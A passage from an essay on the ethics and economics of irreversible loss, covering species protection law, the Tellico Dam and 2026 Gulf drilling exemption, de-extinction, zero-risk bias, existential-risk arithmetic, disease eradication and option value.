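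Russow concluded that people value individual animals rather than species, largely for their beauty, and want animals like them to keep existing. This explains why pandas get more protection than mites. It gives little reason to protect Rice's whale as a separate species, because it looks so much like its relatives that biologists needed skulls and DNA to tell them apart.

Elliott Sober was sympathetic to conservation but doubted most of the usual arguments for it. In *Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism* (1986), he considered the claim that we should save species because we don't know what they might be good for. He replied that if we know nothing about the consequences, a species is as likely to be harmful as useful, so ignorance alone gives no reason to save it. He also saw a problem for people who value the diversity of life. Losing one species hardly reduces that diversity, so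 it is hard for them to object to any particular loss, even if they would be appalled to lose thousands.

Sober thought works of art were a better comparison for species. People value an original painting partly for its rarity and history, without thinking it has interests. Similarly, it can be reasonable to save the rare whales first. But museums insure their paintings for finite sums and occasionally sell them, so this comparison can't support protecting a species at any cost.

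### The fish and the dam

In 1973, the US Congress passed a law that seemed to protect species beyond the animals that belong to them. Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to ensure that nothing they did, funded or authorised would jeopardise the survival of a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. Congress entirely excluded only insect pests that posed an overriding risk to people.

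A few months before the law passed, a zoologist named David Etnier discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation, had been building the Tellico Dam there since 1967, and the dam's reservoir would flood the only stretch of river where anyone had found the fish. Snail darters were endangered because all of them, perhaps 10,000 to 15,000, lived in one place, not because they were rare in the way that Rice's whales are. Scientists knew of about 130 species of darter and were finding roughly one more every year.

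When opponents of the dam went to trial in 1976, it was about 80% complete. The TVA had spent $78 million, and some $53 million of public money would be lost if the project stopped. The trial judge found that closing the dam would very probably threaten the snail darter's survival, but he refused to stop the project, partly because Congress had made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". The government couldn't recover that money, but it could raise more, while nobody could bring back the snail darter once it was extinct. The appeals court ordered the TVA to stop, saying it had no way to calculate how much a dam must cost before it is worth more than a species.

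The Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *TVA v. Hill*, in June 1978, when spending had passed $100 million. Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion, available from Justia, does not depend on any view of the fish's worth. A 1966 law had asked agencies to preserve the habitats of threatened species only as far as practicable and consistent with their main purposes, but Congress dropped that qualification in 1973. Burger inferred that Congress wanted to stop extinctions "whatever the cost", and wrote that courts had no authority to make "fine utilitarian calculations" when Congress considered the value of endangered species "incalculable".

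The word "incalculable" came from a House committee report. The committee pointed out that chemists had learned to make a substance that regulates human ovulation only because they first found it in a common plant, and said other plants might hold cures for cancer. This is the argument from ignorance that Sober later attacked. His objection works if we can say nothing at all about what a species might do, but it overlooks that a decision to keep a useless species can be reversed later, while the destruction of a useful one can't. Even so, the ability to decide later has limited value. The committee meant that nobody knew what a species was worth. Burger made a much stronger claim when he read the statute as a rule that no cost was too high.

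### How the rule acquired a price

Congress took fewer than five months to change the law, according to Mondaq. It created the Endangered Species Committee, which soon became known as the God Squad because it can allow an extinction. The duty in section 7 now applies "unless such agency has been granted an exemption", in the text published by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service as *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*. Six senior federal officials sit on the committee, together with someone from each state affected. The Congressional Research Service, in *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), lists what the committee must normally find before it grants an exemption:

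- There is no reasonable alternative that would spare the species.
- The benefits of the project outweigh those of other courses of action.
- The project matters to a whole region or to the country.
- The applicant followed the procedure in good faith.

The committee must also require reasonable measures to limit the damage.

In January 1979, the committee weighed the fish against the dam and unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. It concluded that the dam was not worth finishing, even though about 95% of it was built. The dam's supporters then went back to Congress, which exempted Tellico by legislation (EBSCO, *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter*), and the TVA closed the gates that autumn.

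The snail darter survived, because biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers and later found more elsewhere. The government took it off the endangered list in 2022. Three years later, a team led by researchers at Yale reported that it was a population of the stargazing darter, not a separate species. If they are right, the Supreme Court stopped a dam to protect one population of a species rather than a whole species, though the fish in the river were the same animals under either classification.

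The committee granted only two exemptions in the next 47 years, in 1979 and 1992. A court later overturned the one concerning spotted owls, according to Earthjustice's *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration*.

### Oil drilling and Rice's whale

The committee must also grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. In March 2026, Pete Hegseth became the first secretary to make that finding. On 31 March, the committee voted unanimously to exempt federally regulated oil and gas exploration, development and production in the Gulf of Mexico. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and a lease can last about 40 years. Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent some of the groups suing over the decision, says that earlier cases each concerned one project and one species, while this one covers a whole industry and could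 affect at least 20 species.

The committee published its order in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026). Federal agencies no longer have to consult wildlife officials about these activities or avoid jeopardising a species, and companies that harm protected animals while carrying them out do not break the Act. The committee also decided that it did not need the usual findings that there was no alternative and that the benefits were large enough. The 1978 amendment had allowed extinction to be weighed against a project's benefits, but the national security route let the government go ahead without assessing what might be lost.

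According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, Hegseth was worried about lawsuits over whale protection. Drilling approvals depend on a biological opinion, in which government scientists assess the danger to protected species, and a court could cancel that opinion. Hegseth admitted that operations faced no halt at the time, but he wanted to remove the threat instead of "waiting to see if it materializes". The United States was at war with Iran, which had closed the Strait of Hormuz, and oil prices were high.

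Hegseth's argument is precautionary, much like the one Congress made for species in 1973, but he was protecting the oil supply. His argument is weaker than Congress's. When a Maryland court canceled a biological opinion in 2024, it delayed the effect so that officials could write a new one, and there was no gap between the two. In *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*, Earthjustice adds that officials had never denied a permit in the Gulf because of the Act. Even if a court did stop the drilling, companies could resume later. Hegseth's best reply would be that even a short interruption can do lasting damage in wartime.

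Government scientists estimated in 2022 that 51 Rice's whales were left, so a ship that kills one whale kills about 2% of the species. In 2025, they found that oil and gas activity could threaten the species' survival unless companies took precautions. Noise from seismic surveys can make it harder for the whales to navigate and communicate. A federal study found that the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed about 17% of the population, as Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*.

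The exemption does not make extinction certain. The committee wrote that existing measures to protect wildlife "shall continue", and the Marine Mammal Protection Act still protects whales. But the Harvard program says it is unclear how anyone could enforce the measures under a law that no longer applies to the drilling. Pat Parenteau, a law professor who helped write the original exemption provision, told Nilsen that an exemption could lead to a species' extinction.

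Opponents have so far failed in court, mostly without getting a ruling on whether the exemption was lawful:

| Date | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | District of Columbia | A judge refused to block the committee's meeting. |
| June 2026 | Maryland | A judge dismissed a challenge to the 2025 biological opinion, because the exemption had made it moot. |
| November 2026 | District of Columbia | The court dismissed three suits against the exemption, because only appeals courts can hear them. |
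| 6 January 2027 | Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court | Judges will hear argument on whether the committee can attach protective measures to an exemption. |

Farah's *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (2026) reports the Maryland ruling. RTTNews' *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) covers the three November dismissals, which the environmental groups have 60 days to appeal.

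The Fifth Circuit case will not help the whales much. Environmental groups and oil and gas interests both asked the court to review the exemption, but the environmental groups withdrew their petitions, and the court refused to let the Center for Biological Diversity join the case. Only the industry and the government remain, according to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026). The judges will therefore consider whether the exemption has too many conditions, and no party will argue that it has too few. If the industry wins, the whales could lose the protection that the committee said it was keeping.

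In 1973, supporters of the Endangered Species Act talked about grizzly bears and whooping cranes. When their rule meant giving up a hundred-million-dollar dam for a fish that almost nobody had heard of, Congress promptly found a way around it. The legislators may still have been sincere, since people can believe that nothing would replace a species and still refuse to give up everything else for it, as Sunstein noted about incommensurable losses. The way the decision was made is more troubling. Officials compared the fish with the dam and chose the fish, and Congress overruled them. In the Gulf, nobody made such a comparison.

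### Can a species come back?

All of this assumes that extinction is final. In April 2025 a Texas company, Colossal Biosciences, announced that it had reversed the extinction of the dire wolf, a large predator that disappeared from the Americas more than 10,000 years ago. It presented three white pups as dire wolves.

The company's scientists had recovered DNA from a tooth about 13,000 years old and a skull about 72,000 years old. They compared it with the DNA of grey wolves, then made 20 changes to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, mainly to alter size, build and coat. They put the nuclei of the edited cells into dog eggs, and dogs carried the embryos.

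Many biologists said that the pups were grey wolves. Colossal itself estimated that dire wolves and grey wolves share 99.5% of their DNA. A wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so the remaining 0.5% is about 12 million differences, and the company had edited 20 places. An earlier genetic study had found that the two lineages separated more than five million years ago. Canid specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor stand-ins for them in the wild.

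Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, replied that people draw the boundaries between species, and that an animal that looks like a dire wolf can reasonably be called one. She later described the pups as grey wolves with 20 edits. Her first answer would fit Russow's view fairly well. If we care about dire wolves because they were big, pale and impressive, three big, pale wolves restore some of what we lost. On Rolston's view they restore nothing, because the dire wolf's line of descent ended thousands of years ago and these animals belong to a different one.

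A less famous experiment came closer. The last bucardo, a wild goat from the Pyrenees, died in 2000, but scientists had frozen some of her cells. They put the nuclei of those cells into domestic goats' eggs, and in 2003 a surrogate mother gave birth to a clone with a bucardo's complete nuclear DNA. It died within minutes because its lungs had not formed properly. Even a healthy clone would have had no male to breed with, so the bucardo would have died out again with her. Bringing back a lasting population would require cells from many animals and somewhere for the young to live. Bringing back Rice's whale would also require another kind of whale to carry the calves, and nobody has ever cloned a whale. The extinction of Rice's whale would therefore still be irreversible at any realistic cost.

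Nevertheless, Doug Burgum, the US Secretary of the Interior, immediately welcomed the dire wolf pups as a new basis for conservation and complained that species went onto the endangered list and never left it. He told his staff that anyone anguished about losing a species now had a chance to bring it back. Less than a year later, he chaired the committee that exempted oil drilling in the Gulf. The committee's order doesn't mention de-extinction, so there is no reason to think the wolves affected the vote.

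Burgum's argument would matter a great deal if its premise were true. If scientists could restore a species for, say, $50 million, it would be hard to justify spending $100 million to prevent its extinction, unless people thought the original lineage was worth the difference. But no one can do this yet, so a government that relied on it would be giving up living whales with no proven way to bring the species back.

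Cloning has been more useful for species that still exist. Every black-footed ferret alive in 2020 descended from the same seven animals, so the species had little genetic variety. That year, scientists used cells frozen since 1988 to clone a ferret that had no living descendants. In 2024, another clone from the same cells gave birth, and two of her kits survived.

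## Is removing a danger entirely worth more than reducing it?

In 1978, Chief Justice Burger read the Endangered Species Act as an order to stop extinctions at any cost. A rule like that requires officials to eliminate a danger, not just reduce it. Many people have the same preference about dangers unrelated to species.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One lowers the chance of a flood this year from 10% to 9%, and the other lowers the chance of a chemical leak from 1% to zero. Either disaster would kill a million people, so each programme prevents 10,000 deaths on average. Removing the risk of a leak still seems like the better choice.

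### The appeal of zero

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to an outcome because it is certain. They offered participants either 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure 3,000. But when the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first with each probability divided by four, so someone who weights each outcome by its probability should prefer the 3,000 option in both pairs or the 4,000 option in both.

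They found something similar with insurance. Students imagined a policy on their property, priced so that they were undecided about buying it. They were then offered an alternative at half the price. After a loss, there was an even chance that the insurer would collect the other half and cover the loss in full. Otherwise it would return the premium and pay nothing. Someone who dislikes risk in the way economists usually assume should have bought the half-price policy, but 80% of the students refused it.

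Kahneman and Tversky also reported an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Someone forced to play Russian roulette can pay to remove one bullet from the gun. Going from four bullets to three removes one chance in six of dying, and so does going from one to none, yet most people think they would pay much more to remove the last bullet. If anything, they should pay less for the last one, because a person facing four bullets will probably not live to spend the money on anything else.

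Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, asked about a choice closer to the one between the flood and the leak. They mailed a questionnaire to company executives, economists, environmentalists, judges, legislators and specialists in hazardous waste, and 433 people replied. In one question, waste leaking into the groundwater causes eight cases of cancer a year in a city of two million people and four cases a year in a city of one million. Respondents ranked three ways of spending a limited clean-up budget. Half saw a version in which the complete clean-up did less good, shown in brackets in the table.

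| Option | Cases in the larger city | Cases in the smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up both sites partly | 8 → 4 | 4 → 2 | 6 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 8 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city's site completely | 8 → 6 (or 7) | 4 → 0 | 6 (or 5) |

When every option prevented six cases, 18% of respondents ranked the complete clean-up best. That shows little, since someone who thinks the options are equally good may still put one first. When the complete clean-up prevented only five cases, it should have come last, but 42% ranked it higher and 11% ranked it first. Legislators, judges and environmentalists did this most often, and economists and waste specialists did it least often.

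Baron and colleagues call this zero-risk bias. They suggest it helps explain why Superfund, the American programme for toxic sites, insisted on complete clean-ups. The evidence is modest, because most respondents ranked the worse option last, only about 9% of the legislators replied, and a postal questionnaire can't show why people answered as they did. Some may have reasoned that a clean site needs no further inspections, which would be a good reason to finish cleaning one up.

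The preference for zero risk isn't universal either. *Baseline Risk and Preference for Reductions in Risk-to-Life* (Horowitz and Carson, 1993) reports a survey in which people preferred to reduce risks that were larger to begin with. Respondents also cared about how well the government would reduce the risk and how doing so would affect the environment, so people in all of these surveys may be judging more than the probabilities.

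### Why one danger gives no premium

The expected harm from a danger is its probability multiplied by the loss, so removing one percentage point of risk is worth the same at any starting level, however large the loss is. If the whole human future is at stake, a programme that removes one percentage point saves 1% of that future in expectation, whether it cuts the risk from 10% to 9% or from 1% to zero.

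When there are several dangers, eliminating a small one can be slightly worse than reducing a larger one by the same number of percentage points. If this century holds a 10% chance of extinction by pandemic and an independent 1% chance of extinction by asteroid, humanity survives both with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. Removing the asteroid risk raises this to 90%, while cutting the pandemic risk to 9% raises it to 90.09%. Removing the asteroid risk helps less because people saved from an asteroid are more likely to die in a pandemic anyway than people saved from a pandemic are to die from an asteroid.

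So far nothing favours zero except the way people feel about it. That changes when the same danger returns again and again.

### A risk that returns every century

Let *v* be the value of a century in which humanity survives, and let *r* be the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − *r*, through two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

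*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

| Risk in every century | Expected value of the future |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4*v* |
| 10% | 9*v* |
| 9% | 10.1*v* |
| 2% | 49*v* |
| 1% | 99*v* |
| 0.01% | 9,999*v* |
| 0 | no limit |

Permanently lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% per century adds about one century to the expected future. Permanently lowering it from 1% to zero adds more than any finite number of centuries, at least on paper, since the universe will not support life forever. Eliminating the risk therefore has special value in this case, but most of the practical gain comes before the risk reaches zero. Going from 1% to 0.01% already adds 9,900 centuries.

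Someone who expects the million-year future in the earlier discussion of Parfit's wars must think the risk of extinction is about 0.01% per century. If it were 20%, humanity's chance of lasting even 50 centuries would be about one in 70,000.

Nobody today can set the risk for all time, however. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from this model, which he takes from Toby Ord, and asks what it would be worth to reduce the risk in our own century only. Call the value of the future *W*. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of getting through this century, and if it does, it gains *v* and then faces the same prospects as before, worth *W*. Therefore:

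*W* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *W*)

If someone removed all of this century's risk, humanity would be certain to get *v* + *W*. The gain is *v* + *W* − *W*, which is *v* regardless of the size of the risk. Removing a 20% risk raises the chance of survival a lot, but survivors can expect only a short future, worth 5*v*, and 20% of 5*v* is *v*. Removing a 1% risk raises the chance of survival only a little, but survivors can expect a long future, worth 100*v*, and 1% of that is also *v*.

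Removing a fraction of the risk is worth that fraction of *v*, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.1*v* if the risk is 10% per century and *v* if it is 1%, so going from 1% to zero is worth ten times as much as going from 10% to 9%. The gain is larger because later centuries are safer when the risk is 1% per century than when it is 10%. Reaching zero adds no premium, since cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% would be worth exactly half as much as removing it.

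This is awkward for people who think both that extinction is likely and that preventing it matters far more than anything else. The Cold Takes blog estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million would help about 100 million people. But if the risk is 20% in every century, and 10 billion people are born in each century that humanity survives, the same reduction is worth about 500 lives. Preventing 10,000 untimely deaths today would do far more good.

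Thorstad reaches this conclusion while agreeing that future lives count. He accepts his opponents' ethics and arithmetic, then shows that their pessimism about the risk undermines their case for reducing it. He also tries several ways to rescue that case.

One is to suppose that later centuries will be worth more than ours. If the *N*th century from now is worth *N* times as much as this one, removing this century's risk is worth 5*v* when *r* is 20%. If value grows with the square of *N*, it is worth 45*v*. If value grows with the cube, as it might if people settled planets in every direction at once, it is worth 605*v*. But the same assumptions raise the value of removing the risk far more for someone who thinks the risk is low. At 0.2% per century, growth with the square makes it worth about 500,000*v*. Thorstad also doubts that such growth is likely, because demographers expect the population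 to shrink, and expansion into space would have to start soon to make much difference.

Another option is to suppose that we can lower the risk in every future century. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of *v*, while cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*. Removing it completely would be worth an unlimited amount, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve this.

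### Does the danger pass?

The rescue he takes most seriously is the time of perils hypothesis, a phrase that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to this hypothesis, extinction is a serious danger for a few centuries, because people have acquired powerful technology before learning to handle it, and the risk then drops to a very low level if they survive. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, including this one, and let *S* be the value of the safe future after it. Removing this century's risk is then worth

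*v*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*

The first term cannot exceed *v*, so any very large value has to come from the second. That term is the chance that this century would have been fatal, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table applies the formula to a risk of 20% during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
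|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16*v* | 9*v* | 4*v* | 1.3*v* | 1.0*v* |
| 0.1% | 160*v* | 83*v* | 28*v* | 3.9*v* | 1.0*v* |
| 0.01% | 1,600*v* | 820*v* | 269*v* | 30*v* | 1.0*v* |

Thorstad compares two people. One has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but can expect a long, happy life if she survives, so it makes sense for her to spend nearly everything on getting through the weekend. The other faces the same daily risk for a whole year. She will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

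Anyone who defends the large numbers in the table therefore has to explain why the period of danger will be short and why the risk will then stay low. Technology will presumably keep getting more powerful, which seems to suggest more danger later. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how wisdom could reduce the risk so steeply, and he considers unity among nations as an example. A country with 5% of the world's people might neglect a global danger because it bears only a twentieth of the harm. A united world would bear all of it, and so would have about twenty times as much reason to act. That would help, but twenty times is far short of the two-thousandfold reduction needed to bring the risk from 20% to 0.01%.

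Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that existential risk will rise for a time and then fall towards zero. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they move workers and research into safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he points out that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, while most pessimists blame technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a country that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. And the model assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, although each country would like the others to pay for everybody's safety. A comment on Thorstad's 2022 post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, suggests that Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends mainly on safety research cutting the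 risk exponentially and quickly. If so, the model gives little independent reason to expect the danger to pass.

Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but removing all natural risks would barely change the total risk. Ord puts natural risks together at one in 10,000 per century, and the total risk this century at one in six. A colony on Mars would be a poor refuge from an engineered disease, because ships could carry the disease there.

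Thorstad leaves out one argument, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He says it raises too many separate questions for one paper. The omission matters because many of the pessimists he is answering think AI is the largest danger, and some also expect it to end the dangerous period.

Even if none of these arguments succeeds, defenders can reply that the hypothesis might still be true. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 160*v* in expectation, even if it is worth only *v* in the other nine cases. The effort that was worth 500 lives becomes worth about 80,000, which is more than the 10,000 deaths but still a tiny fraction of 100 million. The value stays near *v* only if one is more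 than 99.9% sure that the hypothesis is false. Thorstad shows that the arguments for it are inconclusive, which falls well short of justifying that much confidence. However, this reply lets a small probability of an enormous future decide the matter, and many people distrust that kind of reasoning.

### When zero stays zero

The danger from smallpox has fallen to almost nothing and stayed there. The disease killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. No animal carries the virus, so it could not return from the wild, and countries stopped vaccinating their populations. This saved money every year and some lives, because the vaccine killed about one in a million first-time recipients.

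Polio shows what happens when a danger is reduced almost to zero but not removed. In 2023 the wild virus paralysed twelve people, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where campaigns had once brought the number even lower. The next year it paralysed 99. The fall from hundreds of thousands of cases a year to twelve prevented nearly all the suffering, but health workers everywhere still had to vaccinate each new generation of children. Countries could stop paying for protection only if cases fell to zero, and even then not at once, because one of the vaccines contains a weakened live virus that can occasionally start outbreaks.

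Eliminating a danger also ends the need for precautions against it. Below some level, those precautions are a much greater burden than the remaining cases, but they must continue until the danger is gone. This is a sound reason to value the last step more than the steps before it, and it doesn't depend on zero-risk bias. It applies when a danger cannot return once it has been eliminated. A government that brought the risk of nuclear war to zero for a year would still have to guard against it the next year, because people would remember how to build the weapons.

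Eradication also made people more vulnerable. Most people alive today have never had a smallpox vaccination, so if the virus returned, far more people would be susceptible than in 1970. Eradication was plainly worthwhile, but it replaced a steady harm with a small chance of a very large one.

Part of that risk comes from the last known stocks of the virus, which are kept in freezers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at a Russian laboratory near Novosibirsk. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, agreed that the laboratories should destroy the stocks in June 1999, but it has repeatedly postponed the destruction.

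Supporters of destroying the remaining laboratory stocks of smallpox virus point to Janet Parker, a medical photographer who died after catching smallpox in Birmingham in 1978, almost certainly from a laboratory in her building. If the virus no longer existed, no accident could release it. Those who want to keep the stocks say that scientists may still need live virus to test drugs and vaccines, and that somebody may have an undeclared supply. Laboratories that keep the virus now can still destroy it later, but once they destroy it, they can no longer choose to keep it.

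Scientists have published the full genetic sequence of smallpox, and in 2018 a Canadian team described how they had built its relative, the horsepox virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. This weakens the case for destroying the smallpox stocks, because doing so would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. It also weakens the case for keeping them, because researchers might be able to make the virus again.

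### Driving a species extinct on purpose

Few people regret the eradication of a virus, but deciding whether to eradicate an animal species is harder. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025) examines when it would be right to wipe out a species by changing its genes. Its nineteen authors, who include ethicists, biologists and social scientists, concluded that it might occasionally be acceptable, "but only extremely rarely."

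Their leading candidate is the New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat living flesh, and the infections that follow can kill cattle, deer and sometimes people, slowly and painfully. For decades, governments have bred the flies in huge numbers, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aeroplanes, so that wild females mate with sterile males and leave no young. This cleared the fly from North and Central America, though it has since returned to Central America. It survived across most of South America, where the method would probably cost too much.

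Genetic changes could make the method much cheaper. Scientists have already bred a strain whose female larvae mature only if fed an antibiotic, so breeders can release males alone. With further work they might add a gene drive, which passes a trait to nearly all of an animal's offspring and so could spread the lethal change through wild flies for many generations. The fly's return to Central America is a strong argument for eradicating it completely. As with polio, countries that clear it locally have to keep guarding their borders until it is gone everywhere.

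Some people object that every species has value for its own sake. Kaebnick and colleagues answer that this fly's value would have to come simply from being a species, which is a highly contested idea. The fly's disappearance from North and Central America did no known serious damage to the environment, though nobody has studied its ecological role well. Most of the group found the case for eradication compelling. They also worry that disgust at parasites may lead people to accept it too easily, and mention that conservationists treat rare condors for lice that live on no other bird.

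Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, but the harm comes from the parasite inside the mosquito, so the mosquitoes that carry it in Africa are a weaker candidate for deliberate extinction than they might seem. Bed nets, vaccines and perhaps a gene drive that leaves mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite could eliminate it while the mosquitoes survived. That would also be a deliberate extinction, but one easier to justify. For rats and mice, which eat rare seabirds on islands, the paper rejects any local eradication that has more than a negligible chance of spreading to the whole species. In each case, it prefers the smallest permanent loss that would end the harm.

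Permanence is therefore the attraction of eradicating the screwworm and also the main reason to hesitate. If the fly turned out to have some important role, nobody could be sure of putting it back. (According to The Hastings Center's *The existential possibilities for genome modification of species*, the case for deliberate eradication gives little support to an aggressive God Squad. A committee that lets an industry endanger a whale is not ending a comparable harm.)

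Governments could leave some of the choice open by keeping a colony of screwworms after eliminating the fly everywhere else. Kaebnick and colleagues would still count the species as fully extinct, because their definition excludes animals in holding facilities. By the definition used so far, the fly would not be extinct, and people would have to decide whether to keep the colony, as they have had to with the smallpox in the freezers.

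They would also have to settle who decides. For most releases of modified animals, the authors want the people who live nearby to have the main say, especially Indigenous peoples, who have rights over their own land. A country that wiped out its own screwworms could bring in flies from a neighbour if it regretted the decision. It could not do that after a full extinction, which gives people who live far away a stronger claim to take part in the decision.

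## How should one choose when one of the options cannot be undone?

If a government wiped out wild screwworm flies but kept a colony, it would pay for the colony every year, perhaps only to be able to change its mind. Economists have a precise way of working out whether that option is worth the money, which depends on what the government might learn later.

### Waiting to learn

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher considered when the mere prospect of learning more is a reason to leave nature alone. Sunstein describes their example as a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging.

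In a made-up example, an official is deciding whether to dam a valley. The dam would be worth 60 if she builds it now and 50 if she builds it next year, because waiting would lose the region a year's electricity. Keeping the valley wild is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and a wildlife survey will reveal which by next year.

| Choice | If the wild valley is worth 0 | If the wild valley is worth 100 | Average |
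|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Never build | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Wait for the survey, then decide | 50 | 100 | 75 |

Waiting is the official's best option, because she can build next year if the survey finds nothing and keep the valley if it finds something. If she thinks she must choose between building now and never building, she will build. She doesn't have to be afraid of risk to prefer waiting, since in the table an even chance of 100 is worth exactly 50.

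Without the survey, waiting would be worth only 50, so the information is worth 25 to her. She loses it if she builds now. Arrow and Fisher wanted decision-makers to count that loss against the irreversible option, whose benefits should be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". Building now is then worth 60 − 25 = 35, less than the 50 she would get by leaving the valley alone.

Waiting can be the best choice even when the valley is probably worthless. If the chance that it is worth 100 falls to 30%, never building is worth 30 and building now is worth 60, but waiting is worth 65.

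It stops paying when delay is too expensive. Let *c* be the cost of a year's delay, so that a dam built next year is worth 60 − *c*. Waiting is then worth

½ × 100 + ½ × (60 − *c*) = 80 − *c*/2

This is more than 60 only if *c* is less than 40. If the region is so short of electricity that a year's delay would mean a loss of 45, the official should build now, even though there is an even chance that building will destroy something worth more than the dam.

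The result also depends on how hard the dam is to undo. Suppose she could remove it next year and fully restore the valley for free. If she built now and the valley turned out to be worthless, she would keep the dam, worth 60. If the valley turned out to be valuable, she would have the first year's electricity, worth 10, and then the valley, worth 100. The average is 85, so she should build now. Waiting is better only if restoring the valley would cost more than 20.

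### When the lesson comes too late

Fisher later set out three conditions for giving extra credit to a reversible option, in a passage that Sunstein quotes:

1. People are uncertain about the future costs and benefits of the alternatives.
2. They can expect to become less uncertain as time passes.
3. At least one of the alternatives is irreversible.

For waiting to be worthwhile, the news must also be able to change the decision. If the wild valley could be worth at most 40, the official would build no matter what the survey found, so she would lose 10 by waiting and gain nothing.

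Extinction meets the third condition. The second is harder to meet, because we have to learn what we need to know before the loss happens. In the early 2000s, biologists in Panama watched a fungus spread eastwards through the highlands, killing most of the frogs in one place after another. They collected golden frogs before the fungus reached them. The species has since disappeared, or nearly disappeared, from the wild, but it survives in captivity. The biologists acted before they could be sure what would happen to those frogs, and they could have released them if the fungus had stopped. Sunstein calls this approach "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn".

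The biologists had a warning because other frogs had already died, but humanity has no similar population to learn from. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that human extinction can happen only once and has not happened yet, so people's beliefs about its likelihood are highly speculative. People tend to dismiss unprecedented dangers, and if they are wrong to dismiss this one, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

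We have to learn about an irreversible catastrophe before it happens, from sources such as theory or smaller accidents. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Postponing the test to finish the calculation made sense, but a year's delay in which nobody did any calculations would have left them no better informed.

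### Staying alive while undecided

Option value also matters when we doubt that humanity's future will be good, because survivors can stop having children later if life turns out badly, but extinction cannot be undone. The earlier calculation left this out. It found survival worth less than extinction given a 49% chance of a good future and a 51% chance of an equally bad one, but it assumed that nobody would make any further decisions.

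Let *F* again be the number of future lives, and let *s* be the chance that people in a bad future would recognise it and end it peacefully before most of those lives began. The expected value of survival is then

0.49*F* − 0.51(1 − *s*)*F*

This is positive if *s* is more than about 4%. So someone who leans slightly towards pessimism still has a good reason to favour survival for now. Someone who gives a good future only a 30% chance would need *s* to be above 57%.

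There are two reasons to think *s* could be low. Handfield expects the last generations to be reluctant to stop having children even when they should. The people who decide may also not be the ones who suffer, as under a lasting dictatorship or if animals do most of the suffering. Separately, Benatar could ignore the argument because he thinks coming into existence is always a harm, so no news about the future would change his mind.

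### From the Rio Declaration to two narrower principles

Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. They can still argue that a measure costs too much for what it achieves, and they need only apply the approach "according to their capabilities". Because of the word "or", irreversible damage seems to count even if it is minor, which is the same problem as in the wisdom tooth example.

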